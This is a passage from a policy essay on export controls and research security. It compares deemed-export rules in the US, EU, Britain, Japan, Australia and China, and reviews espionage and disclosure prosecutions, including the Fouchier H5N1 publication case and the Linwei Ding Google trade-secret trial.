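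A federal jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The contract placed the technical data under export controls and limited who could see them, so the ITAR's provision for university research did not apply, even though graduate students' experiments in a university laboratory may look like fundamental research. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the arms list.

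Roth's case is a poor guide to an AI researcher's risk. He was working on a military aircraft under a contract with explicit restrictions, and he went ahead after a warning. An honest mistake in classifying training code would be different, and BIS usually deals with such mistakes through civil penalties.

Those penalties have been small for universities. Princeton agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000 for sending animal pathogens to research institutions abroad without licences. In 2013, BIS imposed a suspended $100,000 penalty on the University of Massachusetts Lowell for sending atmospheric sensing equipment to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List.

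Both universities had shipped physical goods. The exclusion does not cover these, and shipping them leaves invoices and customs records. A deemed export can happen in a conversation that nobody writes down, so BIS depends heavily on employers to report their own violations. The low number of public cases against universities is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers break the rule.

### Nationality as a measure of risk

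The most obvious objection to the rule is that citizenship is weak evidence of what someone will do with controlled information. The rule requires a licence for a Chinese citizen who has spent ten years in California and intends to stay, but not for a Canadian who plans to join a company in Shenzhen next month.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general complained that a person born in Iran could escape the deemed-export rule by becoming a Canadian citizen, and recommended using country of birth. BIS asked for comments in 2005. Universities and companies opposed the change, and in 2006 BIS kept its existing test.

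After this dispute, the Commerce Department set up an advisory committee, which concluded in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that the rule no longer served its purpose. The committee proposed a shorter list of controlled technologies and lighter treatment for organisations with good controls of their own. For technologies that remained on the list, it wanted the government to consider a person's past residence and activities as well as citizenship. BIS still uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

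The government's best reply is that nationality only determines whether a review takes place. The review itself covers education, employment and military service, and the employer can argue that the applicant's skills are exceptional. This is a fair answer for people who need a licence, at least where licensing policy leaves BIS some discretion, but nobody reviews the people who don't need one. One practical advantage of the nationality test is that a university can apply it by checking a passport and a residence permit, whereas few universities could judge a student's loyalties and most would not want to.

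A second objection is that knowledge leaves with people anyway. An engineer may work under a licence for two years and then go home with everything she has learned. The government tries to address this through licence terms that limit her access to what her job requires and have her promise in writing not to pass it on without authorisation. The Corson panel's worry about visitors who spend a long time on a project gives this approach some support, since the terms at least keep the most sensitive files out of reach. But American officials can do little to enforce the promise once she is abroad, and it is hard to separate the licensed technology from her general skill as an engineer.

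The rule also stops applying when a licensed employee becomes a permanent resident, even though the reason for it may remain. Under BIS's standard terms, the employer keeps a record of the date this happens. From that day the company can show the employee the same files without a licence, although the employee can still resign and move abroad.

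## How other countries control research knowledge

Governments agree on much of what to control. About forty of them, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and most EU members, negotiate a common list of sensitive technology in the Wassenaar Arrangement and then write it into their own law. China is not a member and keeps its own lists. Because members share a list, a converter chip that needs an export licence in the United States will usually need one in Germany too. Countries' rules differ more on publishing a paper about the chip or explaining it to a foreign colleague.

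### The EU's exemption for basic research

The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of listed goods, software and technology from the EU. Emailing a controlled file to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does making it accessible to people there, but showing it to a foreigner on campus does not. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a visitor from outside the EU can read controlled technology in a university laboratory without a licence, but needs one before taking it home.

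Listed technology is exempt from control if it is already in the public domain or results from basic scientific research. The regulation defines such research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". As a rough guide, the Commission uses Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised to track how close a technology is to use. Results from levels 1 and 2, where researchers observe a principle and work out what it might be good for, generally qualify. Results from levels 3 and 4, where researchers show that the idea works in a laboratory, may qualify depending on the case, and results from higher levels do not. Industry funding makes a project less likely to qualify, especially if the sponsor can review the paper or ask for exclusive use of the results.

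The exemption for public information covers only what is already public, so an intention to publish does not exempt a paper. The Commission gives the example of a researcher who wants to send an American journal an article containing listed technology for signal analysers. A general licence covers sending that technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because the journal has readers worldwide. The researcher can cut the passage describing the technology, restrict access to it or apply for an individual licence. The Commission adds that usually only a small part of a paper is specific enough to need a licence.

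This guidance is not binding, and national authorities and courts make the actual decisions.

### The Fouchier case

The main court case testing the exemption concerned bird flu. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes the case as the first time anyone in Europe needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

The H5N1 virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to find out whether it could evolve to spread more easily. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health, his team engineered mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Ferrets have respiratory systems similar to ours, so the new virus could presumably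 cause a human pandemic. Fouchier announced the result in September 2011 and submitted a step-by-step account to *Science*.

The US government's biosecurity advisory board unanimously recommended publishing without some of the methods. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because the findings would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains. The board then considered a revised manuscript and reversed its recommendation by 12 votes to 6.

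Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish the paper, because the EU list covered H5N1 and the technology for producing it. They had no other legal means of examining the paper before it appeared, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, received an unconditional licence three days later and published in June. He and the medical centre then challenged the requirement in court.

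Charatsis sets out Fouchier's arguments and the ministry's replies in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier argued that the project was basic research because it sought the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. He also argued that the information was already public, since scientists had published the techniques for modifying flu viruses in 2000 and past pandemics had revealed the mutations. The ministry replied that the overall aim might be fundamental but the individual experiments had practical objectives. It added that familiar methods can still produce new results, and that the journal's interest in the paper showed they had done so in this case.

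In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because it took the regulation's main purpose to be stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court held that the basic-research exemption did not apply because showing how to make a flu strain transmissible between mammals was a practical goal. It found that the paper was not in the public domain because the team had made choices that led to entirely new outcomes. It also held that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports.

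The Amsterdam appeals court annulled that judgment in July 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. It reasoned that Fouchier already had his licence, so a ruling could not improve his position, and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told The Trench that the common opinion was that researchers still needed a licence. Anyone who wanted a ruling on whether the exemption applied would have to go to court before applying for a licence.

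Most experiments try to make something happen. If that alone is a practical goal, as the Haarlem court's reasoning implies, little laboratory work counts as basic research. Fouchier was not an ideal person to make this objection, however. Van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier had at other times described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

The ruling seems to have had little effect on other scientists. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch researchers published about 100 manuscripts a year containing information on listed pathogens. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the foreign ministry received no licence applications for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015. Perhaps few of those papers were detailed enough to need a licence, but many authors probably never asked whether they needed one.

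### An AI paper under the same reasoning

Suppose a Dutch university group trains a model to write working attacks on web browsers and wants to publish the method. The group is studying how this ability arises during training, but a criminal could follow the same steps. The EU list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", so parts of the paper might well need a licence. An exemption covers disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, but a general training method fits it poorly.

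The authors could claim the basic-research exemption. A ministry following the Haarlem court would answer that building a model that can break into a browser is a practical goal. They would gain little from the Commission's scale, because a model that succeeds in laboratory tests is at about level 4. They might also point out that every technique they used was already public. Fouchier made that argument and lost, and it is even weaker for a training recipe, whose value lies largely in the choice and order of known techniques.

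The code would be harder to exempt than the paper because the basic-research exemption covers technology but not software. Listed code is exempt only if it is already public or widely sold. In AI, the code is often the most useful part of a publication. The researchers would have to settle all this before uploading anything to a preprint server, whereas American researchers can rely on their intention to publish.

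The control list matters more than the exemption for an ordinary paper on training methods. Such a paper has an obvious practical aim, but neither the EU list nor the American one covers it. If the EU added advanced models to its list, many European papers on how to train them could need a licence.

Enemark objects that governments in such cases can only allow full publication or forbid it. He proposes a permit that would let researchers send the findings to selected recipients. The Dutch group could then publish its conclusions and give the code to a few security laboratories. Enemark concedes that this would probably do less for the researchers' careers than normal publication.

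### Research security in Europe

European governments also try to protect research that no export list covers. The EU's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. For *European research security* (2025), James, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed more than 85 officials, funders, university managers and experts, mostly in seven EU countries. They found that no country had established research-security practices across its whole research system, and that smaller institutions were often the furthest behind.

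France is among the strictest countries. According to Walker-Munro's *Research security and the international collaboration dilemma*, academics must pass a screening by French intelligence to work in the "restricted zones" that hold the country's most sensitive research. Germany relies more on universities, where security ethics committees review risky proposals much as other committees review animal experiments.

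### Britain

Britain kept the EU's dual-use rules after leaving the bloc, including the exemptions for basic research and public information. It also vets foreign researchers before they arrive, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). *Trusted research and innovation*, from Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, explains that foreign students and researchers need an ATAS certificate if knowledge in their field could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. Citizens of some countries, including the United States, Japan and EU members, are exempt.

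ATAS therefore depends on the applicant's nationality and subject rather than on particular files. A Chinese doctoral student in a relevant branch of machine learning applies once, before getting a visa, and her supervisor doesn't need permission each time he shows her something. The drawback is that officials have to use a research proposal to judge the risk, often years before anyone knows what the project will produce. James and colleagues found no equivalent scheme in any of the seven countries they studied.

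The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined how AI research is protected in its 2025 study *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*. According to Cardiff University's summary, *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), the study found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that researchers had little incentive to follow the government's guidance. Researchers also found it hard to predict how others might misuse their work, and checking foreign partners took a lot of time without a clear picture of current threats.

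The study's 13 recommendations included regular government guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk, and making grant funding conditional on universities training new staff and research students in security. Another was to standardise risk assessments before publication across major journals and publishers, as DIGIT reports. This would work poorly for AI, because the preprint is often out before a journal can assess the paper. A university assessment before the preprint would come early enough, but it would depend on the same researchers who said in the study that they struggle to foresee misuse.

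### Japan and Australia

Japan used to have a large gap in its controls. Its foreign exchange law required a licence for giving listed technology to a non-resident, but a foreigner became a resident after six months in the country or on taking a job there. In May 2022 the government extended the requirement to residents under strong foreign influence. They fall into three groups:

- people bound by an employment or similar contract to a foreign government or company
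- people who receive substantial income from a foreign government, with a threshold of 25% of their annual income
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

The rule applies to Japanese citizens too. A professor in Tokyo who draws a third of her income from a Chinese government talent programme cannot receive listed technology without a licence, while a Chinese colleague with no such ties can, once he is a resident. Such ties are a better guide to risk than nationality, but they are much harder to check, and universities rely largely on what people declare about themselves.

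Japan does not require a licence for basic scientific research or for sharing technology in order to make it public, for example by sending a manuscript to a journal. Under these rules, Fouchier could probably have submitted his paper without a licence.

Australia moved closer to the American model with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which made it an offence to supply listed technology to certain foreign persons inside Australia without a permit. The Act does not count Australian citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and it exempts citizens of about 25 friendly countries. The government began enforcing the new offences in March 2025.

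After universities raised concerns, the Act included an exemption for fundamental research. It covers basic and applied research if the researchers intend to disclose the results, or would ordinarily publish them, and nobody has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. An Australian group could therefore discuss an unpublished training method with a Chinese student even if the method were on the list.

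Before this, Australia depended more on visas and voluntary guidelines. *‘How is research dangerous?’*, by Walker-Munro and Young, describes a case in which the government refused a visa to a doctoral student in Queensland over alleged links to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He was still able to finish his doctorate and return to China. Walker-Munro and Young also note that the guidelines for universities had not changed since 2021, and that the taskforce behind them had said nothing about the security implications of generative AI.

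### China

China controls AI knowledge mainly through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, the commerce and science ministries added several AI techniques to the part that requires a licence, including speech technologies and methods for recommending content to individual users. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose most valuable asset was its recommendation algorithm. The change gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

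The catalogue applies to transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. It suits the sale of a company better than the publication of a paper, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI still put model weights online. A separate export control law covers listed dual-use items and applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreigners, even inside China.

Chinese officials have also tried to keep people with this knowledge in the country. *The Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been required to hand over their passports. Such measures can restrict the spread of tacit knowledge, which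 a list of technologies hardly covers. Because the measures are informal, researchers have no published criteria to consult and no obvious way to appeal.

### Nationality, affiliation and intent to publish

The table compares how each place treats listed technology. Other countries' rules for sharing it within their own borders range from no control to checks on a person's income.

| Place | Sharing it with a foreigner already in the country | Is an intention to publish enough? |
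|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on latest citizenship or permanent residence | Yes, if the researchers are free to publish |
| EU | Not an export until the technology leaves | No |
| Britain | Generally not an export; ATAS vets some nationalities before arrival | Probably not, since the exemptions match the EU's |
| Japan | Depends on residence and, since 2022, on foreign ties | Yes, for sharing that serves to make it public |
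| Australia | Depends on citizenship or permanent residence | Yes, unless there are security restrictions on disclosure |
| China | Can count as an export whatever the foreigner's nationality | No clear general rule |

A test based on nationality misses citizens who are paid by a foreign entity. Japan's test covers them, but it relies on them to report their income truthfully. The EU does not assess individuals at all, which leaves visitors free to learn anything they can remember.

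The difference over publication matters most for joint work. If laboratories in Boston and Rotterdam write a paper together about listed technology, the Boston co-author may be free to send the draft to a journal while the Rotterdam co-author needs a licence. A similar difference arose in 2012, when Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had also made an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, published his paper in *Nature* about a month before Fouchier's appeared. American authorities reviewed Kawaoka's paper for biosecurity but, as Charatsis notes, did not use export controls.

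## What espionage cases in universities and AI companies show

Court records are the best public evidence of how research knowledge leaks. The accusations vary widely, though news reports tend to call all such cases espionage. Some defendants stole trade secrets or broke export rules. Others hid a job with a Chinese employer from the agency that funded their research, and officials criticized a few researchers for legal collaborations.

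The main American law against such theft is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offences, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Published research cannot be a trade secret, so a professor who explains her published papers to a Chinese university commits neither offence, even if she hides that the university is paying her.

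### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and other threats from China. According to the Justice Department (2020), about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China.

The department never defined what made a prosecution part of the initiative. In December 2021, the journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published findings from a database they had compiled of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases, a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many cases were still open, and some defendants, such as alleged hackers in China, will probably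 never appear in an American court, so the last figure does not mean that the other defendants were cleared.

The weakest cases in the Justice Department's China Initiative were those against academics. Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, most of them for errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that more of the initiative's cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction. In July 2021 the department abruptly dropped a group of cases against visiting scientists. Documents from the litigation revealed disagreement within the FBI over whether the prosecutions were wise, and doubts about whether the scientists had broken the law.

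In February 2022 the US Justice Department dropped the China Initiative's name and returned to the program's original emphasis on espionage and trade-secret theft, according to ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine. The initiative had become so controversial that prosecutors in two cases tried to keep any mention of it out of court. By August 2025 officials were considering reviving it, according to Tong (2025), *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’*.

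A programme aimed at China will charge many people with ties to China, so the ancestry figure does not prove bias by itself. How cases end is more informative. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, the lawyer Andrew Kim studied a random sample of 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, inferring the ancestry of the 187 defendants from their names. He concluded that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be innocent. Names are an imperfect guide to ancestry, and a defendant who avoids conviction may still be guilty. But if China simply steals more than other countries do, that would explain a higher number of cases against Chinese defendants, but it would not explain why those cases would be weaker.

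Kim's later study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covered cases from 1996 to 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. This is well below the Justice Department's percentages, but the figures measure different things. The department's 80% covers only economic espionage, which by definition involves a foreign government, and "some connection to China" is a looser test than stealing for China's benefit.

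### Academics who hid foreign ties

The most prominent academic defendant was Charles Lieber, a pioneer of nanoscience who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. His research group received more than $15 million from US agencies between 2008 and 2019. Harvard did not know that he had also signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government recruitment scheme. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the contract entitled him to up to $50,000 a month and about $1.5 million for joint research in Wuhan.

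A jury convicted Lieber in December 2021 of lying to federal authorities about the arrangement and failing to report income from it. He served two days in prison and six months of home confinement, and paid a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets, and scientists in his field ordinarily publish their work. In April 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. The prosecution therefore did not keep his expertise in the United States, and may well have contributed to his leaving.

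The other three well-known cases collapsed:

- Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which by law cannot fund joint work with Chinese institutions. A jury deadlocked in June 2021. The judge acquitted him that September because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to defraud NASA.
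- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was at home with his wife and daughter when agents arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors said he had failed to disclose Chinese connections when applying for a grant from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, after officials at that department indicated that the application had not required him to list them.
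- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, did not tell his university about a position at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him in 2022 on four of eight counts. The trial judge threw out three of the convictions, and in July 2024 an appeals court reversed the last one because his false statement could not have affected any funding decision.

None of the three was charged with theft. Their research was open science that they were free to publish, and the dispute was over what they had to disclose to their employers and funders.

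Hidden ties can still involve real fraud. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, asked for a semester off teaching in 2018 to look after his newborn child. He spent all but three weeks of it in China, under a Thousand Talents contract with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while his university paid his full salary. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to defrauding the university of $20,189. The contract required him to publish in good peer-reviewed journals, so even in this case there was little sign that secret technology was involved.

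More recently, the government has also sought money from universities. In 2024, three universities each paid between about $300,000 and $700,000 for not disclosing foreign support for researchers who were seeking or receiving federal grants. In one case, Huawei was funding the lead researcher. The government can settle such cases without proving that a scientist meant to deceive.

### Data, materials and approaches to students

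Yunhai Li's case comes closer to ordinary theft. Li, a Chinese citizen, researched breast cancer at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In July 2025 the local district attorney charged him under Texas law with theft of trade secrets, a felony, and tampering with a government record, a misdemeanour. Neither is an espionage charge, which would be federal. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied unpublished research data to personal cloud accounts, one of them with a Chinese provider, and that officers stopped him as he tried to leave for China. The tampering charge concerned a form on which he had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding and affiliations. According to court papers, Li said he had a right to keep the data.

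Much of that data might eventually have appeared in a journal, so the alleged loss was partly the chance to publish or patent first. Academics have traditionally considered such data theirs to take to their next job. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, suggests that the prosecutions and other incentives may be pushing universities to treat more research as proprietary. That would strengthen their position in cases like Li's, but the results they keep proprietary would no longer qualify for the fundamental research exclusion.

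Some cases that officials present as research threats do not involve knowledge leaving the country. Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling a crop-killing fungus into the United States and lying to investigators. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already served. Prosecutors did not charge her with taking research out of the country.

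Academics are rarely convicted of breaking export rules. Apart from John Reece Roth, the plasma physicist in Tennessee, the main example is Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer and adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. A jury convicted him in 2019 over a scheme to obtain high-speed chips with military uses and ship them to China, and a judge later sentenced him to 63 months in prison. Shih's associate had posed as a domestic customer to get access to the American manufacturer's design service. The chips were made for Shih under false pretences, and no university had planned to publish anything about them.

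In May 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, reported that a man calling himself Charles Chen had posed online as a Stanford student and approached several students, mostly women who studied China. He encouraged one to visit Beijing at his expense and to move their conversation to WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. The newspaper found that he had no connection to Stanford. Experts it consulted thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security.

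There is reasonably good evidence that an impostor contacted students, but the experts only inferred his link to Chinese intelligence. The newspaper also alleged a much wider effort to collect information on AI research at Stanford, relying mainly on anonymous interviews. It did not identify any stolen AI secret or any student who had agreed to spy.

Some harm comes from collaboration that breaks no law. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes an American professor who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The center does not allege that the professor committed a crime or hid anything. Scientists often share genetic data of this kind, and the mistake was to trust this partner with it. Congressional reports have since raised similar objections to joint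 work in AI.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding's case is the most important for AI because he took unpublished knowledge from a frontier company. Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the files he copied described the design of Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and of its systems built on graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. The charges did not involve model weights or a training recipe. Google has published papers on several generations of its TPUs,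 but it kept the details in these files secret, partly to stay ahead of Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips.

The Wire China reconstructed the theft from evidence at the trial. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He began in May 2022, the month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by spring 2023. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

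When Rongshu's chairman asked whether there were confidentiality requirements on material from Google's internal website, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once one had left the job. His answer is a reasonable rough account of how trade-secret law treats an engineer's general skill, but it does not excuse taking the documents, and he had not yet left Google.

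He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build computing clusters in China. To get into MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, he named a Google vice president as a reference and, according to prosecutors, answered the programme's emails himself from a fake account. While he was in China raising money, an intern swiped his badge at the office in California so he would appear to be there.

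Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator asked him by phone whether he had another job. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Within weeks, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google discovered the scale of the copying only at the end of December, after someone outside the company told it about a presentation he had given in Beijing. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back there.

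Prosecutors divided the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. His lawyers argued that the notes were for his own use and that the secrets were worth less than Google claimed. There was no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that Ding never did the things he had supposedly spent months intending to do. The jurors found him guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they deliberated for three hours.

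Ding's espionage convictions did not stand, although Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that he had copied the files to benefit himself and his company. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge calling the evidence for this "overwhelming". But Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, and the evidence that he wanted to work with state-controlled organisations dated from that autumn. Prosecutors might have argued that he stole the secrets again when he downloaded them in December, by which time he had those plans, but the judge found that they had not put this to the jury.

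Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. By comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more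 than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles company, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Justice Department. His files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches.

Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The sanctions law covers those who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the government did not need to show that Ding was working for China. MiraclePlus is an odd target in one respect, because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus too.

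It is unclear how much China would have gained from the files. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or any part of it, from the 105 documents. He was a paid witness, but some of Ding's experience in China supports his view. One company's recruiter warned that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that its engineers might struggle elsewhere, and an investor turned down Ding's project because it lacked technical detail. A well-funded team that already knew how to build clusters might still have found much in the documents to save it time.

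### Which safeguards would have helped

Each case can be checked against the three obvious remedies: an export licence, a duty to disclose foreign ties, and ordinary security such as access limits and monitoring.

| Case | Export licence | Disclosure rule | Ordinary security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Probably no help | Little help; he lied when asked | Probably would have stopped him |
| Gong | Not needed for access, as he was a US citizen | Little help | Could have limited or caught the transfer |
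| Li (alleged) | Unlikely to cover cancer data | Might have prompted earlier questions | Could have limited or caught the copying |
| Shih | Already required; he evaded it | No help | Better checks on the customer might have worked |
| Lieber | No help with publishable work | Already in place; he lied | No help |
| Hu, Chen, Tao | No help with publishable work | Clearer rules might have avoided the cases | No help |
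| Shared genetic data | Unlikely to apply | No help; the tie was not hidden | No help; a review of the partner might have |

The deemed-export rule does not cover US citizens or permanent residents, so it probably did not apply to the two engineers who took the most sensitive files. Gong was a citizen of both the US and China. Ding was about to become a permanent resident in 2020 and probably was one by the time he began copying files in 2022. If so, Google could show him any of its chip designs without a licence. Taking listed designs to China might have been a separate offence, but someone prepared to steal them was unlikely to apply for an export licence.

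Google had several chances to stop Ding. Its records showed his laptop in China on days when his badge records showed him in California, but nobody compared the two. Its monitoring software looked for details such as a document's author and internal folder, which were lost when he pasted the text into his notes. Some of this is easier to see in hindsight, since the software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. But Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts, or searched Ding's account history properly after finding the first 66 files.

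This kind of security also works regardless of a thief's nationality or destination. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Export rules would not have applied to a move between two companies in California.

### How much theft goes unseen

Security officials tend to think the prosecutions understate the problem. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls China the broadest, most active and most persistent espionage threat to the United States, and CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists thefts of cruise missile and warship technology committed long before the China Initiative. Successful theft may leave no trace. Google has one of the best security teams in the industry, but it needed an outside tip to uncover Ding,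 even though he had promoted himself on stage.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose breaches. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data was involved.

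Even a detected theft may not be recorded as espionage. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observe that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Ding's conviction is now for trade-secret theft alone, although he had told a Shanghai talent programme that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

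Critics of the China Initiative reply that officials exaggerated the threat by counting paperwork offences as spying. For universities, the record supports the critics. Investigators searched hard for academic spies for more than three years and mostly found undisclosed jobs and grants, and several of the best-known cases failed in court. If large numbers of professors had been passing on valuable secrets, such a thorough search should have caught more of them. But it would have missed most sharing of tacit knowledge, which happens in conversation and is usually legal.

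The argument from undetected theft is much stronger for AI companies. They hold large amounts of valuable unpublished knowledge, thousands of their employees have access to some of it, and Ding's methods were crude. One known case and the possibility of undetected ones are not enough to estimate how often such theft happens, but a company does not need that estimate to decide whether an engineer should be able to send himself 14,000 pages.

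## Security conditions attached to research funding

A government that funds research can refuse to pay for work with a particular foreign laboratory and still let its grant holders publish everything they find. It can do this without export licences or prosecutions. Researchers who dislike the terms can turn the money down, but few American academics can afford to, because the federal government pays for about half of university research.

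### From disclosure to risk review

Current policy goes back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump issued in January 2021. *NSPM-33* (White House, 2021) directed agencies to protect government-supported research from foreign interference, while noting that scientists share much of this research broadly. According to Donovan, in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), the memorandum addressed the specific problem of researchers who hid their ties to an adversary's military with the adversary's encouragement.

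Applicants for federal grants must now disclose all their funding and affiliations, foreign and domestic. Agencies once used different disclosure forms, and the case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen failed because of what one agency had required him to disclose. The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) reports that six large agencies had adopted common forms by February 2026.

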